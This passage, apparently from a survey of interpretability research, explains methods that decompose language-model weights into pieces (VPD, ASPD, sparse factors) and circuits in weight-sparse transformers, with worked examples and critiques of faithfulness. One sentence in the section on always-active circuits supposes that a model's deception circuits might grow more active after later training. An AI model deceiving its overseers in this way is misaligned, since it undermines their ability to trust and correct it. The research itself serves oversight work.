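A piece with an importance of 1 stays at full strength, while a piece with an importance of 0 can have any strength from nothing to full. The masked network has to give the same output as the original, and a penalty on *g* pushes the predicted importances down. Doing well on both requires reserving high importance for the pieces that the input needs.

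In the 50-neuron network, APD and SPD disagreed about the matrix that carries the neurons' results back to the stream. APD split it into about 100 parts, one for each function. SPD found 50 pieces that the network always used together, which amounts to one indivisible part. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD was wrong because *k* was badly chosen. So even in a toy network, a setting of the method could determine how many parts it seemed to find.

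### Why the unneeded pieces must be removable in any combination

A simpler test would remove all the unneeded pieces at once and check that the output stays the same. A false decomposition of the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which copies its input, can pass that test. Suppose the inputs point in only four directions, at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. We give each direction its own piece, which reads from that direction and writes to it.

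| Piece | Output for the input (1, 0) |
|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0) |
| 45° | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 90° | (0, 0) |
| 135° | (0.5, −0.5) |
| All four together | (2, 0) |

The input (1, 0) points along 0 degrees, and the 0° piece alone copies it perfectly. Each of the other three inputs is also copied perfectly by its own piece, so the network seems to need only one piece at a time. A valid split into the 0° and 90° pieces looks worse, because inputs at 45 or 135 degrees need both.

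But the four pieces add up to twice the identity matrix. Halving them all corrects the sum, but the 0° piece then turns (1, 0) into (0.5, 0). Reproducing each input now takes three pieces, its own and the two at 45 degrees to it, compared with an average of 1.5 for a split into two perpendicular pieces.

We could instead keep the pieces at full size and add a fifth part, the negative of the identity matrix, to correct the sum. The five parts then add up to the original matrix, and removing every part except the 0° piece still gives the right output for (1, 0). This split fails only if we leave in some of the supposedly unneeded parts. For example, keeping the 45° piece as well gives (1.5, 0.5), which is too long and points the wrong way.

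Bushnaq and colleagues tested a similar case. They trained a toy network to represent five features in two dimensions, with an identity matrix in the middle, and let SPD split that matrix into up to 20 pieces. SPD used only two, although it could have used five, one for each feature direction.

Methods that decompose activations, such as transcoders, are prone to feature splitting, in which one broad feature tends to break into several narrower ones as researchers allow more features. In the extreme case, a method could give every training example its own feature and reproduce the network's outputs without describing how the network computes them.

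The requirement also makes it possible to combine explanations of single prompts into an explanation of the whole model. If one set of pieces explains the output on one prompt and another set explains the output on a second, the two sets together should still explain both outputs.

Two pieces can therefore both count as important on an input even if removing them together changes nothing. Suppose one adds 3 to a logit and the other subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both count as important.

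### VPD and its five losses

Nobody can test every combination, because even 1,000 unneeded pieces have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets. SPD samples combinations at random, which can miss the harmful ones. Suppose 500 of the unneeded pieces each add 0.01 to a logit and the other 500 each subtract 0.01. Under random masks, these contributions mostly cancel out, and the logit typically moves by about 0.09. But keeping every piece that adds and removing every piece that subtracts moves it by 5.

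Goodfire, an interpretability company, addressed this in May 2026 with adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, which searches for harmful combinations during training. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes its five losses:

1. *Random reconstruction.* The network's predictions should stay close to the original ones, measured by KL divergence, under random masks like those in SPD.
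2. *Adversarial reconstruction.* They should also stay close under masks that gradient ascent has chosen to do as much damage as possible. The search can only weaken a piece as far as its predicted importance allows.
3. *Importance minimality.* The predicted importances should be low, so that few pieces count as needed.
4. *Frequency minimality.* No piece should be needed on more inputs than necessary.
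5. *Small remainder.* VPD stores the difference between the original matrix and the sum of its pieces as an extra part, so the total is always exact. This loss keeps the extra part small.

The fourth loss, which is new, discourages combining two jobs in one piece. Suppose one piece responds to French and another to legal text, and both write in the same direction. Their sum also has rank one, so they could be merged into a single piece. If each job occurs on 10% of tokens and they never overlap, the third loss is the same either way, because the merged piece is needed on 20% of tokens and the separate pieces on 10% each. The fourth loss grows slightly faster than the frequency. If it grew with the square of the frequency, for example, it would be 0.2² = 0.04 for the merged piece and 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 for the two separate pieces.

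The Goodfire team don't claim that these losses are the best possible, and there is still no general measure of how simple a piece's computation is.

### A language model in 9,972 pieces

The team trained a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters on a broad collection of text. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million parameters, but not its token tables. Of the 38,912 pieces available, 9,972 ended up in use. On average, the model needed 205 of those 9,972, or 2.1%, at each position in the text.

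| Layer | Pieces in use | Needed per position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 2 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 3 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 4 | 3,472 | 92.0 |

If the original matrices have full rank, these pieces can't add up to them exactly, because that would take at least 24 × 768 = 18,432 pieces. But the remainder hardly affects the model's predictions, since leaving it out raises the loss only from 2.71 to 2.72 nats.

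Many pieces respond to recognisable kinds of text, such as conjunctions, newlines or words about time. To measure this, the team showed a language model several passages where a piece was important and one where it wasn't, and asked the model to pick the odd one out. When the team ignored importances below 0.1, the pieces scored about as well as the features of ordinary transcoders.

The team also tested for feature splitting by running VPD with half, twice and four times as many available pieces. VPD used about the same number of pieces each time, while larger transcoders used more features. SPD had earlier shown something similar to splitting when the penalty on importance was too high, but its developers have since attributed this to a mathematical bug.

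### Attention spread over several heads

Elhage and colleagues treated each attention head as a unit, but most of VPD's query and key pieces have substantial weights in more than one head. A piece of a layer's combined query matrix reads one direction in the stream and writes 768 numbers, which in this model are a 128-number contribution to the query of each of six heads.

In the second layer, one query piece is important on 96.7% of tokens and one key piece on 99.8%. Together they make several heads attend to recent tokens, especially the previous one. Removing this query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query pieces had little effect. Several heads therefore share a job that earlier work would describe as one previous-token head. These heads mostly read different parts of the stream, perhaps because together they can carry more information than one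 head.

The same query piece also interacts with a key piece that responds to punctuation and line breaks, which makes heads attend to the last boundary in the text. Another query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" and makes two heads look for an earlier "it" or "there". This crude detector often links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### Six pieces or 150?

The adversarial search changes what a circuit looks like. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. The team looked for the smallest set of pieces that preserves this prediction, once with the adversarial search and once without.

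| Test | 6 pieces, found without the search | 150 pieces, found with it |
|---|---|---|
| Only these pieces, masked by importance | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random masks on the rest | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial masks on the rest | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

Four of the six pieces carry information about gender from "princess" to "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and raise the logits of pronouns. Removing one of the four from the full model changes its top prediction to "his". The small circuit gives its prediction a higher probability than the full model does, because it leaves out the pathways that favour other words and the pieces that suppress those pathways. The 150 pieces are also incomplete, since adversarial masks still lower the probability to 0.443.

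A second example shows that a small circuit can be misleading. After "< u , v", the full model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. When the team removed the pieces that write the second attention layer's output at "v", the probability fell to 0.015, so these pieces clearly matter. In the circuit for this prompt, which has every unneeded piece switched off, removing the same pieces left the probability near 1. Under adversarial masks, removing them lowered the probability to 0.021, much closer to the full model's result.

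The Goodfire team suspect that many published circuits have the same problem, because most search methods don't test for harmful combinations. Miller and colleagues had already shown how much a circuit's score depends on the choice of ablation.

Finding the pieces also doesn't fully explain how they work together. The team's graphs show how strongly one piece influences another on a single prompt, but not the function that connects them through the MLP's nonlinear step, so nobody could compute the model's output from a graph alone.

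### Editing one piece by hand

If a piece of the weights does one job, changing it should change that job and little else. Researchers tested this on a piece of the third layer's MLP that was active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but not on colons elsewhere. They kept its read direction and replaced its write direction with one that raises the logit of "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

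They compared this edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small low-rank change to a matrix. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed the text around emoticons less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less than the manual edit did. The team picked emoticons because the model had several pieces devoted to them. The edit shows that a person can sometimes predict what changing a piece will do, but manual editing isn't yet a better way to edit models.

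### How much of the model do the pieces reproduce?

The decomposed model predicts text less well than the original when the unneeded pieces are weakened or removed. The team measures this gap as "pretraining compute recovered", the share of its training that the original model needed to reach the same loss.

| Pieces left in the model, without the remainder | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
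|---|---|---|
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All, with random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Those with any importance | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| All, multiplied by their importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

A rise from 2.71 to 3.02 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 27% less probability, as a geometric average. Because most of a model's training goes into small improvements at the end, the result in the last row is equivalent to losing 92% of the model's training.

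Removing every piece with zero importance does more damage than applying random masks, which leave those pieces at half strength on average. Taken together, the supposedly unneeded pieces must therefore still contribute something.

The team found only one other published figure, 10%, for a method that replaced the activations of a single layer of GPT-4 with 16 million features. VPD's 8% to 27% covers all four layers, which is harder. But the measure depends on the shape of each model's training curve, so we can learn little from comparing a tiny model with GPT-4.

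The decomposition holds up worse when the adversarial search runs for longer:

| Steps of search | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Giving every token the same probability would produce a loss of at most 10.8 nats, so after 160 steps the masked model is assigning high probability to wrong tokens. Some combinations of "unneeded" pieces therefore still have drastic effects.

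It isn't clear how serious this is. A strong enough search can add up many tiny effects that, much like interference weights, exist only because of superposition, and so make an otherwise correct decomposition fail. The Goodfire team have no precise answer to how much robustness is enough, but they suggest requiring enough to cover the combinations that researchers would realistically remove. They also think a much more robust decomposition than theirs is possible.

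Two runs of VPD on the same model also don't give the same pieces. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, report that the best matches between runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 for one set of directions and 0.51 for the other, where 1 is a perfect match. The best match among a few hundred random directions would be about 0.1, so the runs agree more than chance would predict, but not enough to treat the pieces from either run as the model's only true parts.

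### Circuits that are always active

In the online discussion after VPD's release, one reader asked whether the method depends too much on pieces being rarely needed. The reader argued that the circuits most important for safety might be active on many tokens. For example, the circuits behind a model's deception might be rarely active in pretraining but active much more often after later training.

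One of VPD's developers replied that frequent use isn't a problem in itself, and pointed to the previous-token pieces, which are important on almost every token. The method would have trouble if a layer contained many circuits that were all active on every token, but as soon as their use differs, separating them lowers the training loss. The developer didn't know whether VPD could separate two very common circuits in practice.

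The identity matrix shows why constant use is a problem. It is the sum of the 0° and 90° pieces, but also of the 45° and 135° pieces. If the network always needs both pieces of a pair, it needs two pieces whichever pair is chosen, and no mask may remove either one, so the losses don't favor either pair.

### Decomposing only one task

A full decomposition takes a lot of compute, and much of it goes into parts that a given study won't use. In July 2026, Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore presented a version for a chosen set of inputs.

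Running the method on those inputs alone doesn't work well, because they don't show what a piece does on other inputs. If a prompt only produces the input (1, 0), a piece that reads (1, 0) and a piece that reads (1, 5) both give 1, but on the input (0, 1) the first gives 0 and the second gives 5. According to Vigouroux and Sharkey, Christensen and Riggs decomposed single prompts this way in 2025, so their pieces could have arbitrary effects on other text.

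The targeted method trains on the chosen inputs and on ordinary text at the same time. Each matrix has a catch-all part that holds whatever the pieces leave out. On the chosen inputs, the adversarial search can remove any amount of the catch-all, so the pieces have to work without it. On other text, the catch-all stays in place, and a penalty discourages using the pieces unless they are needed.

Vigouroux and Sharkey used this to extract the pieces that Goodfire's four-layer model uses for CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. The extraction took about 7% as much computation as the full decomposition and found 1,638 pieces. A model made of these pieces alone behaved much like the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, but the divergence was at least 2 on every other language tested. On English, it tended to predict "the" repeatedly.

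They also decomposed a 12-layer model, similar in size to GPT-2 small, on just two prompts: "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python code usually completes with "np" and "pd". The method found 248 pieces, some of which mattered for only one of the prompts. Removing those pieces erased the completions but barely affected other text.

As a stricter test, Vigouroux and Sharkey swapped the write directions within two pairs of pieces in the tenth layer, one pair in attention and one in the MLP. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", but still predicted "np" and "pd" normally in unrelated contexts. This is good evidence that the pieces store the associations, because training had not rewarded pieces that could be swapped and Vigouroux and Sharkey tried no other pairs.

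But short, memorised phrases are an easy test case. The method may also miss backup mechanisms, because the pieces can reproduce the output with only some of the model's mechanisms, leaving the rest in the catch-all.

### Sparse factors

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, August 2026) instead limits each piece to reading from a few of the stream's coordinates and writing to a few. An ordinary piece of a 768 × 3,072 matrix has up to 3,840 such connections. If nine tenths are zero, 384 remain.

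The method approximates a matrix as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. It needs no network to predict importance, and it uses only a small sample of the model's activations to find where errors would matter most. A variant uses only the weights. When replacing one matrix, the original method matched the accuracy of transcoders and VPD with less than 1% of the data they needed, and its circuits for tasks such as choosing the indirect object typically had fewer connections. Yan and colleagues applied it to single matrices in models with up to 27 billion parameters. They also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, counting each layer's queries, keys and values as one matrix, but had to retrain the nonzero numbers to keep errors from accumulating.

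However, a piece with few connections may still do more than one job. The coordinates a piece touches depend on how the residual stream happens to be rotated. The method also doesn't require the unneeded pieces to be removable in any combination, so it has no built-in protection against the false splits that VPD was designed to exclude.

### Larger models and the indirect-object circuit

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) introduces ASPD, a method that connects each piece of a weight matrix to a feature in the model's activations. An encoder finds which features are present in the residual stream, and each active feature switches on one piece. The active pieces are trained to reproduce the matrix's output, whereas VPD compares predictions at the end of the model. ASPD therefore gets a clearer training signal in deep models, where many layers separate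 a matrix from the model's output.

ASPD was tested on one matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B, with an average of 32 active pieces per token. A language model had to pick the odd one out of five passages, so guessing would score 0.20.

| Model | ASPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.22 |

Cao and colleagues also removed the pieces most closely tied to a chosen feature in Qwen-3-8B. The effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they removed random pieces. For VPD, the ratio was 0.9, no better than chance.

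These comparisons come from the developers of a rival method, who may not have found the best settings for VPD. But Yan and colleagues also had trouble with VPD. In their single-matrix tests, the original version couldn't reproduce the model accurately enough for a fair comparison, so they used a version that, like ASPD, learns from the matrix's own output. VPD's results on Goodfire's small model may therefore not carry over easily to larger models.

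Unlike VPD, ASPD doesn't require its pieces to add up to the original matrix or its inactive pieces to be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues found that adding these requirements to a related method generally made the results worse. But without them, the four full-size pieces of the identity matrix would reproduce every output perfectly, with one piece switched on at a time. A piece can therefore be easy to label and edit without being a real part of the original matrix.

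Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 pieces and checked whether the pieces matched a known mechanism, the indirect-object circuit. In one of the circuit's induction heads, they found a query piece that responds to names and a key piece that responds to tokens after names. Removing the pair suppressed the head's induction pattern. They also found a piece in a duplicate-token head that responds to repeated names.

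The output pieces of these two heads were among the strongest inputs to an S-inhibition head, as expected from Wang and colleagues' circuit. Removing one query piece and one key piece from that head greatly reduced its attention to the repeated name. The head's output was connected in turn to the name movers and negative name movers.

The training used no information about the circuit, so these matches are evidence that ASPD can pick out real mechanisms. But researchers were looking for heads and connections they already knew about. Some pieces were also less specific than the job they were supposed to explain. One piece in the induction head, for example, represents "a token after a name", although the task depends on which name it was.

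## What circuits appear when nearly all weights are forced to zero?

Parameter decomposition starts with weights that training has already tangled together. Another approach restricts the weights during training so that each neuron has only a few connections to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models at OpenAI on Python code while holding most weights at zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was non-zero.

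The short post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* explains that setting weights to zero is a simple way to guarantee sparse connections and rule out interference weights, although other methods can also encourage sparse connections. Zeroing the weights also gives the residual stream's coordinates, or channels, a fixed meaning, because rotating the stream would turn most of the zeros into other numbers.

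### Keeping only the largest weights

After each ordinary training step, the software keeps the weights furthest from zero in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, if a matrix may keep two of its four weights and a step leaves them at 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.7, the software keeps 0.9 and −0.7. The optimiser still computes gradients for all four, so a zeroed weight can return if a later step makes it one of the two furthest from zero.

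Training starts with all weights available and gradually lowers the number, usually over the first half of the run. Each neuron keeps at least four non-zero weights, because neurons with fewer tend to stop working.

Most of the models had eight layers, a stream of 2,048 numbers and a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens. Gao and colleagues also set three quarters of the activations inside each block to zero. They left one table dense to store bigram statistics, so that the sparse weights didn't have to.

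### Extracting a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of Python. For example, it has to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark, or identify whether "for" or "while" began a loop. In another task, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string to choose between ".add" for a set and "+=" for a string.

To find the circuit for a task, they treated every neuron and attention channel as a node, along with every place where a block reads from or writes to a channel of the stream. The non-zero weights between nodes are the edges. The software then learns which nodes to keep:

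1. Each node has a number between −1 and 1. The software keeps the node if its number is positive and otherwise freezes the node at its average activation over the training text.
2. As in Edge Pruning, training adjusts only these numbers. It lowers the task loss plus a penalty for each node kept.
3. A switch between "keep" and "freeze" has no slope for gradient descent to follow, so backpropagation uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead.
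4. The software finally searches for the number of nodes that just reaches a target loss, usually 0.15 nats. At that loss, the circuit gives the right answer a probability of about 86%, as a geometric average.

At any given task loss, the circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Part of this difference is due to the constraint itself, since nearly every pair of nodes that could have an edge in a dense model does have one. Gao and colleagues also froze the nodes in each circuit and left the rest of the model running, which severely damaged performance on the task.

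Sparser models had smaller circuits but predicted code less well. Widening a model without adding non-zero weights made circuits smaller and predictions better, because the same number of non-zero weights could be distributed among more possible connections. However, Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

### How a model closes a string

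The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In this task the string always starts inside a bracket, and the tokenizer treats the bracket and the quotation mark as one token, either (" or ('.

1. *Embedding.* One channel of the stream marks the token (" and another marks ('.
2. *Two neurons.* In the first MLP, one neuron reads the channel for double quotes and another reads the channel for single quotes.
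3. *Detector and classifier.* Both neurons write to the same two channels. They write with the same sign to one of them, which therefore detects any opening quote. They write with opposite signs to the other, which is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones.
4. *Attention.* A head in a later layer uses the detector channel as its key and the classifier channel as its value. Its query is almost the same positive number at every token, so it always looks for an opening quote.
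5. *Output.* The head writes the type of quote to one more channel at the current position. A positive value raises the logit of a closing double quote, and a negative value raises that of a single quote.

The 9 edges are two from the embedding channels to the neurons, four from the neurons to the detector and classifier, two from there into the attention head, and one out of it. With simple numbers in place of the trained weights, the MLP produces these values:

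| Token | Double-quote neuron | Single-quote neuron | Detector | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (' | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Any other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the opening quote gets an attention score of 6 and nine other tokens get 0, softmax gives the quote about 98% of the attention. The head's output is then 0.98 for a double quote and −0.98 for a single one.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes these connections as sufficient and necessary for the task. They can perform it without the rest of the model, and the model fails at it if researchers delete them.

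The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 edges in total, including the 9 in the circuit. Because there are so few, Gao and colleagues think it might be possible to trace this circuit without starting from a task. On ordinary code, the output channel is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. But Gao and colleagues picked this channel because it was unusually clean, and other channels respond to more than one thing.

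The description also treats the query as constant, though it isn't perfectly so. Replacing the query with a constant on all the training text raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 for removing it.

### A bracket counter that fails on long lists

In another task, the model has to close a flat list with "]" and a nested list with "]]". Gao and colleagues found a circuit that does this in three steps:

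1. *Detect.* The embedding of "[" writes to three channels of the stream, and one value channel of an attention head adds them up.
2. *Average.* The head's query is almost zero, so it attends about equally to every token so far, like the counting head in Yang and Chiang's majority program. Its output is proportional to the number of opening brackets divided by the number of tokens.
3. *Apply a threshold.* A later head uses this average as its query. The head also has an attention sink, a learned constant in softmax that takes up the attention when no token scores highly. If the average is high enough, the scores exceed the sink and the head raises the logit of "]]".

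For example, suppose the later head's score is 100 times the average and the sink has a score of 15. If the head can attend only to one token and the sink, an average of 0.1 gives the token a score of 10 and 0.7% of the attention. An average of 0.2 gives it a score of 20 and 99.3% of the attention. The threshold is 0.15, where the two scores are equal.

This method should make two kinds of mistake, as made-up numbers show:

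| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | ], right |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | ]], right |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | ], wrong |
| Flat list after a comment with three unmatched brackets | 4 | 20 | 0.2 | ]], wrong |

Gao and colleagues found both mistakes in practice. A code comment with extra brackets made the model close a flat list with "]]". The unpruned model closed long nested lists with "]". The unpruned model's failures on long lists coincided with the shrinking average in the channel that stores the count. Yang and Chiang's program avoids this problem because its MLP and normalisation restore the differences that averaging shrinks.

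Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may count brackets in the same way, though a different method could also fail on long inputs.

Reducing the circuit to three steps took some manual work. Another attention layer amplifies the bracket count, and a later MLP helps turn the result into the right logits. Gao and colleagues checked that a simple multiple of the earlier signal could replace most of what these two parts did, then removed them and scaled up the remaining signals to compensate. They warn that such rescaling can hide superposition. The channels in the simplified circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the omitted parts have another 1,217, so the circuit would be hard to find without the task.

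A third circuit tracks the type of a variable. In the line "current = set()", one head copies the name "current" into the stream at "set()". When the name appears again, a later head matches it to that copy and retrieves the type. The two heads work much like an induction circuit.

Gao and colleagues chose these three tasks because their circuits looked simple, and each took about a day of one researcher's time. On more complicated tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

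### Why sparse models are so expensive

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors multiply dense blocks of numbers quickly, but scattered non-zero weights don't form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units built for dense blocks can do about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip can do about 60 trillion. Training also has to compute gradients for the zeroed weights to determine which ones should become non-zero again.

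Better software could make sparse models more efficient, but Gao and colleagues don't expect them to catch up with dense models, nor do they expect this method to explain a frontier model completely. They hope to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and look for patterns that also occur in dense models.

### Bridges to a dense model

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a particular dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside the finished dense model, with a "bridge" between the two before every attention block and MLP. In each bridge, an encoder converts the dense model's stream into the sparse model's stream, and a decoder converts it back.

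Besides learning to translate accurately, the bridges are trained on runs that combine the two models. The dense model runs up to one bridge, which translates its residual stream so the sparse model can finish, or the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes. Each mixed run is trained to match the dense model's output. This encourages the two models to represent the same information at every stage, but each run switches models only once. With *L* places where a run can use either model, there are 2ᴸ combinations, too many to train on directly.

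They tested the bridges on a dense model with four layers. On a prompt with a double-quoted string, they changed one channel of the sparse model to the value it would have for single quotes. A decoder translated this change into the dense model's residual stream, and the dense model's probability of a single quote rose steeply. Editing a channel that tracks whether a line should end in a colon also made the dense model more likely to put a colon after "return True", but the effect was smaller.

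These two edits show that the bridges can find directions that matter in the dense model, but not that the dense model computes with them in the same way as the sparse model does. Gao and colleagues call the work preliminary. They also found that sparse and dense models predict mostly the same tokens poorly, with about as much overlap as between two dense models trained from different random starts. Some tokens are hard to predict by any method, so this overlap would be expected even if the circuits were different.

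### Drori's replication

A small circuit that does the task may still misrepresent the model it came from. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) tested this with two-layer models trained on simple stories instead of Python. The main result, that sparse models have smaller circuits, mostly held. All three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one for choosing "he" or "she" after a name and for a simplified version of the indirect-object task. For choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only two of the three did, and the difference was smaller. Drori counted nodes rather than edges, so the difference doesn't come only from dense models having more edges between the same nodes.

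Drori then found four ways in which the circuits were unfaithful:

- *They could do a nonsense task.* Drori changed the right answers in the pronoun task to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so pruning did find the real task easier, but the model had no reason to contain a circuit for the nonsense one.
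- *They dropped attention patterns.* In the full model, one head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit had no query or key nodes, so the same head attended equally to every token. It still worked because its remaining value nodes were almost silent except at names.
- *Nodes changed their meaning.* One node was negative on female names in the circuit but positive on male names in the full model. Another identified questions in the circuit, but in the full model its value at the end of a sentence didn't depend on whether the sentence was a question.
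- *They behaved differently on new inputs.* Drori extracted circuits for the indirect-object task using only prompts with one male and one female name, and tested them on prompts with two names of the same gender.

The last test shows how two circuits can agree on every example used for pruning and still follow different rules:

| Prompt | Right answer | Gender of the first name | Opposite of the second name's gender |
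|---|---|---|---|
| "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" | him | him | him |
| "when leo went to the shop, alex urged" | him | him | her |

The full model gave the right pronoun 89% of the time when the names had different genders and 81% when they had the same gender, so it can't have relied only on the second name. Drori repeated the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 runs found only the rule about the second name and were almost always wrong on the new prompts.

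### How pruning can create a circuit

Freezing a node also changes the model, so a search over thousands of nodes may find a set that happens to produce the right answer when frozen. Drori points to earlier work in which masks alone made networks with random weights do well on image tasks. The solution must have come from the masks, because the weights were untrained.

Normalisation can make a single node left after pruning seem to contribute as much as several nodes did before. Suppose ten nodes each add 0.5 in the direction that favours the right answer, and the stream's overall size is 10. Normalisation divides their total of 5 by 10, giving 0.5. If pruning keeps only one of the ten nodes but shrinks the stream to a size of 1, the result is still 0.5.

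Drori tested this by forcing the pruned model to use the full model's normalisation divisors. The circuits then needed many more nodes to reach the same loss. In a model with a stream of 3,072 numbers, they behaved more like the full model on new prompts. In a smaller model they behaved like it less often than before, so fixing the divisors is not a complete remedy.

Drori's results also may not carry over fully to Gao and colleagues' circuits. Drori replaced unwanted activations with zeros instead of averages because this usually gave smaller circuits, but later thought averages might have been more faithful. With averages, the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would have had about 100 nodes. A commenter on the post, however, had generally found that zeros gave larger circuits.

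Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits don't meet a stricter standard called causal scrubbing. Under that standard, the model must still perform the task when researchers replace an irrelevant node's activation with its value on any other text, not just with its average. It must also do so when they swap a relevant node's value for any other that the explanation treats as equivalent.

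The bracket counter has better support than Drori's circuits because it correctly predicted how the full model would fail on unusual inputs. The string-closing circuit has no comparable test.

Drori's criticism applies to the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training makes models easier to understand. But the comparison of circuit sizes also relies on pruning, so Drori suggests choosing a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. One commenter proposed an adversarial search like the one in VPD. The search would have to remove the same combination of nodes for a whole batch so that it couldn't exploit random noise in particular prompts.

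### Describing one weight at a time

Another way to avoid the pruning problem is to leave the model whole and remove a single weight. In July 2026, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* used this approach to test whether individual weights have one consistent use on all kinds of text. The study compared Gao and colleagues' sparse model, one sparse and one dense model from Drori, and Pythia-70m, a dense model with 70 million parameters. For each sampled weight, the procedure was:

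1. Run the model on a large body of text with and without the weight, and find the tokens where its predictions change most.
2. Show those tokens, in context, to a language model, which writes a short Python function to say when the weight matters. For one weight, the function checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".
3. Set the weight to zero everywhere except where the function returns true, and measure how much of the lost performance comes back. Then do the reverse, restoring the weight only where the function returns false.
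4. Repeat with 100 candidate functions, keep the best, and test it on new text.

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010 nats, and restoring it only on tokens where the function returns true lowers the loss by 0.0009. The function then recovers 90% of the effect. To pass, it must recover at least 75%, and restoring the weight on all other tokens must recover at most 25%. The function also can't return true for more than half of all tokens, which rules out descriptions such as "almost always".

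On new text, 17% to 35% of the non-zero weights in the sparse models passed, compared with 5% to 9% in the dense ones. Some of these passes were luck, since a weight's score can change with the sample of text. When the researchers scored each weight on ten separate samples and required a reliable result, 12% to 31% passed in the sparse models and almost none in the dense ones. Using a different language model to write the functions changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the sparse models always did better.

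A neuron's individual weights can also show details that its label omits. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers. It has nine non-zero input weights, and separate ones matter for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

The functions describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. They also take only nearby tokens as input, so they can miss uses that depend on meaning or distant text. One weight in the string-closing circuit had no good description when the input was only the current token, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. The weight passed easily when the input also included the previous eight tokens. Some of the weights that failed may therefore have a simple use that these functions can't express.

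## How much does a short description of a network leave out?

A short Python function that describes when one weight matters covers only a tiny part of a model. Descriptions of whole language models are often even shorter, such as "it multiplies matrices" or "it predicts the next word". Both are just as true of GPT-2 small with random weights, so neither explains why the trained model completes a sentence with "Mary" instead of "John".

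### Five levels of description

Researchers describe networks at five main levels. None of the first four determines the next:

1. *Architecture.* The same transformer layout can learn to continue English text or to add numbers, so the layout doesn't determine the training objective.
2. *Training objective.* Nanda and colleagues' modular-addition network fitted its training examples both before and after it learned to answer new ones, so success at the objective doesn't determine behaviour on other inputs.
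3. *Input-output behaviour.* A network that adds correctly may use the clock algorithm or the pizza algorithm.
4. *Circuit sketch.* Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers. In all of them, one head attends most to the largest number and copies it, but each has different weights.
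5. *Full weights.* Together with the architecture, these determine the output on every input.

The levels also differ in size. A few hundred lines of code, or roughly ten kilobytes, can define GPT-2's architecture. At 16 bits each, the 124,439,808 parameters of GPT-2 small take up 249 megabytes, about 25,000 times as much.

### How much of the file is redundant?

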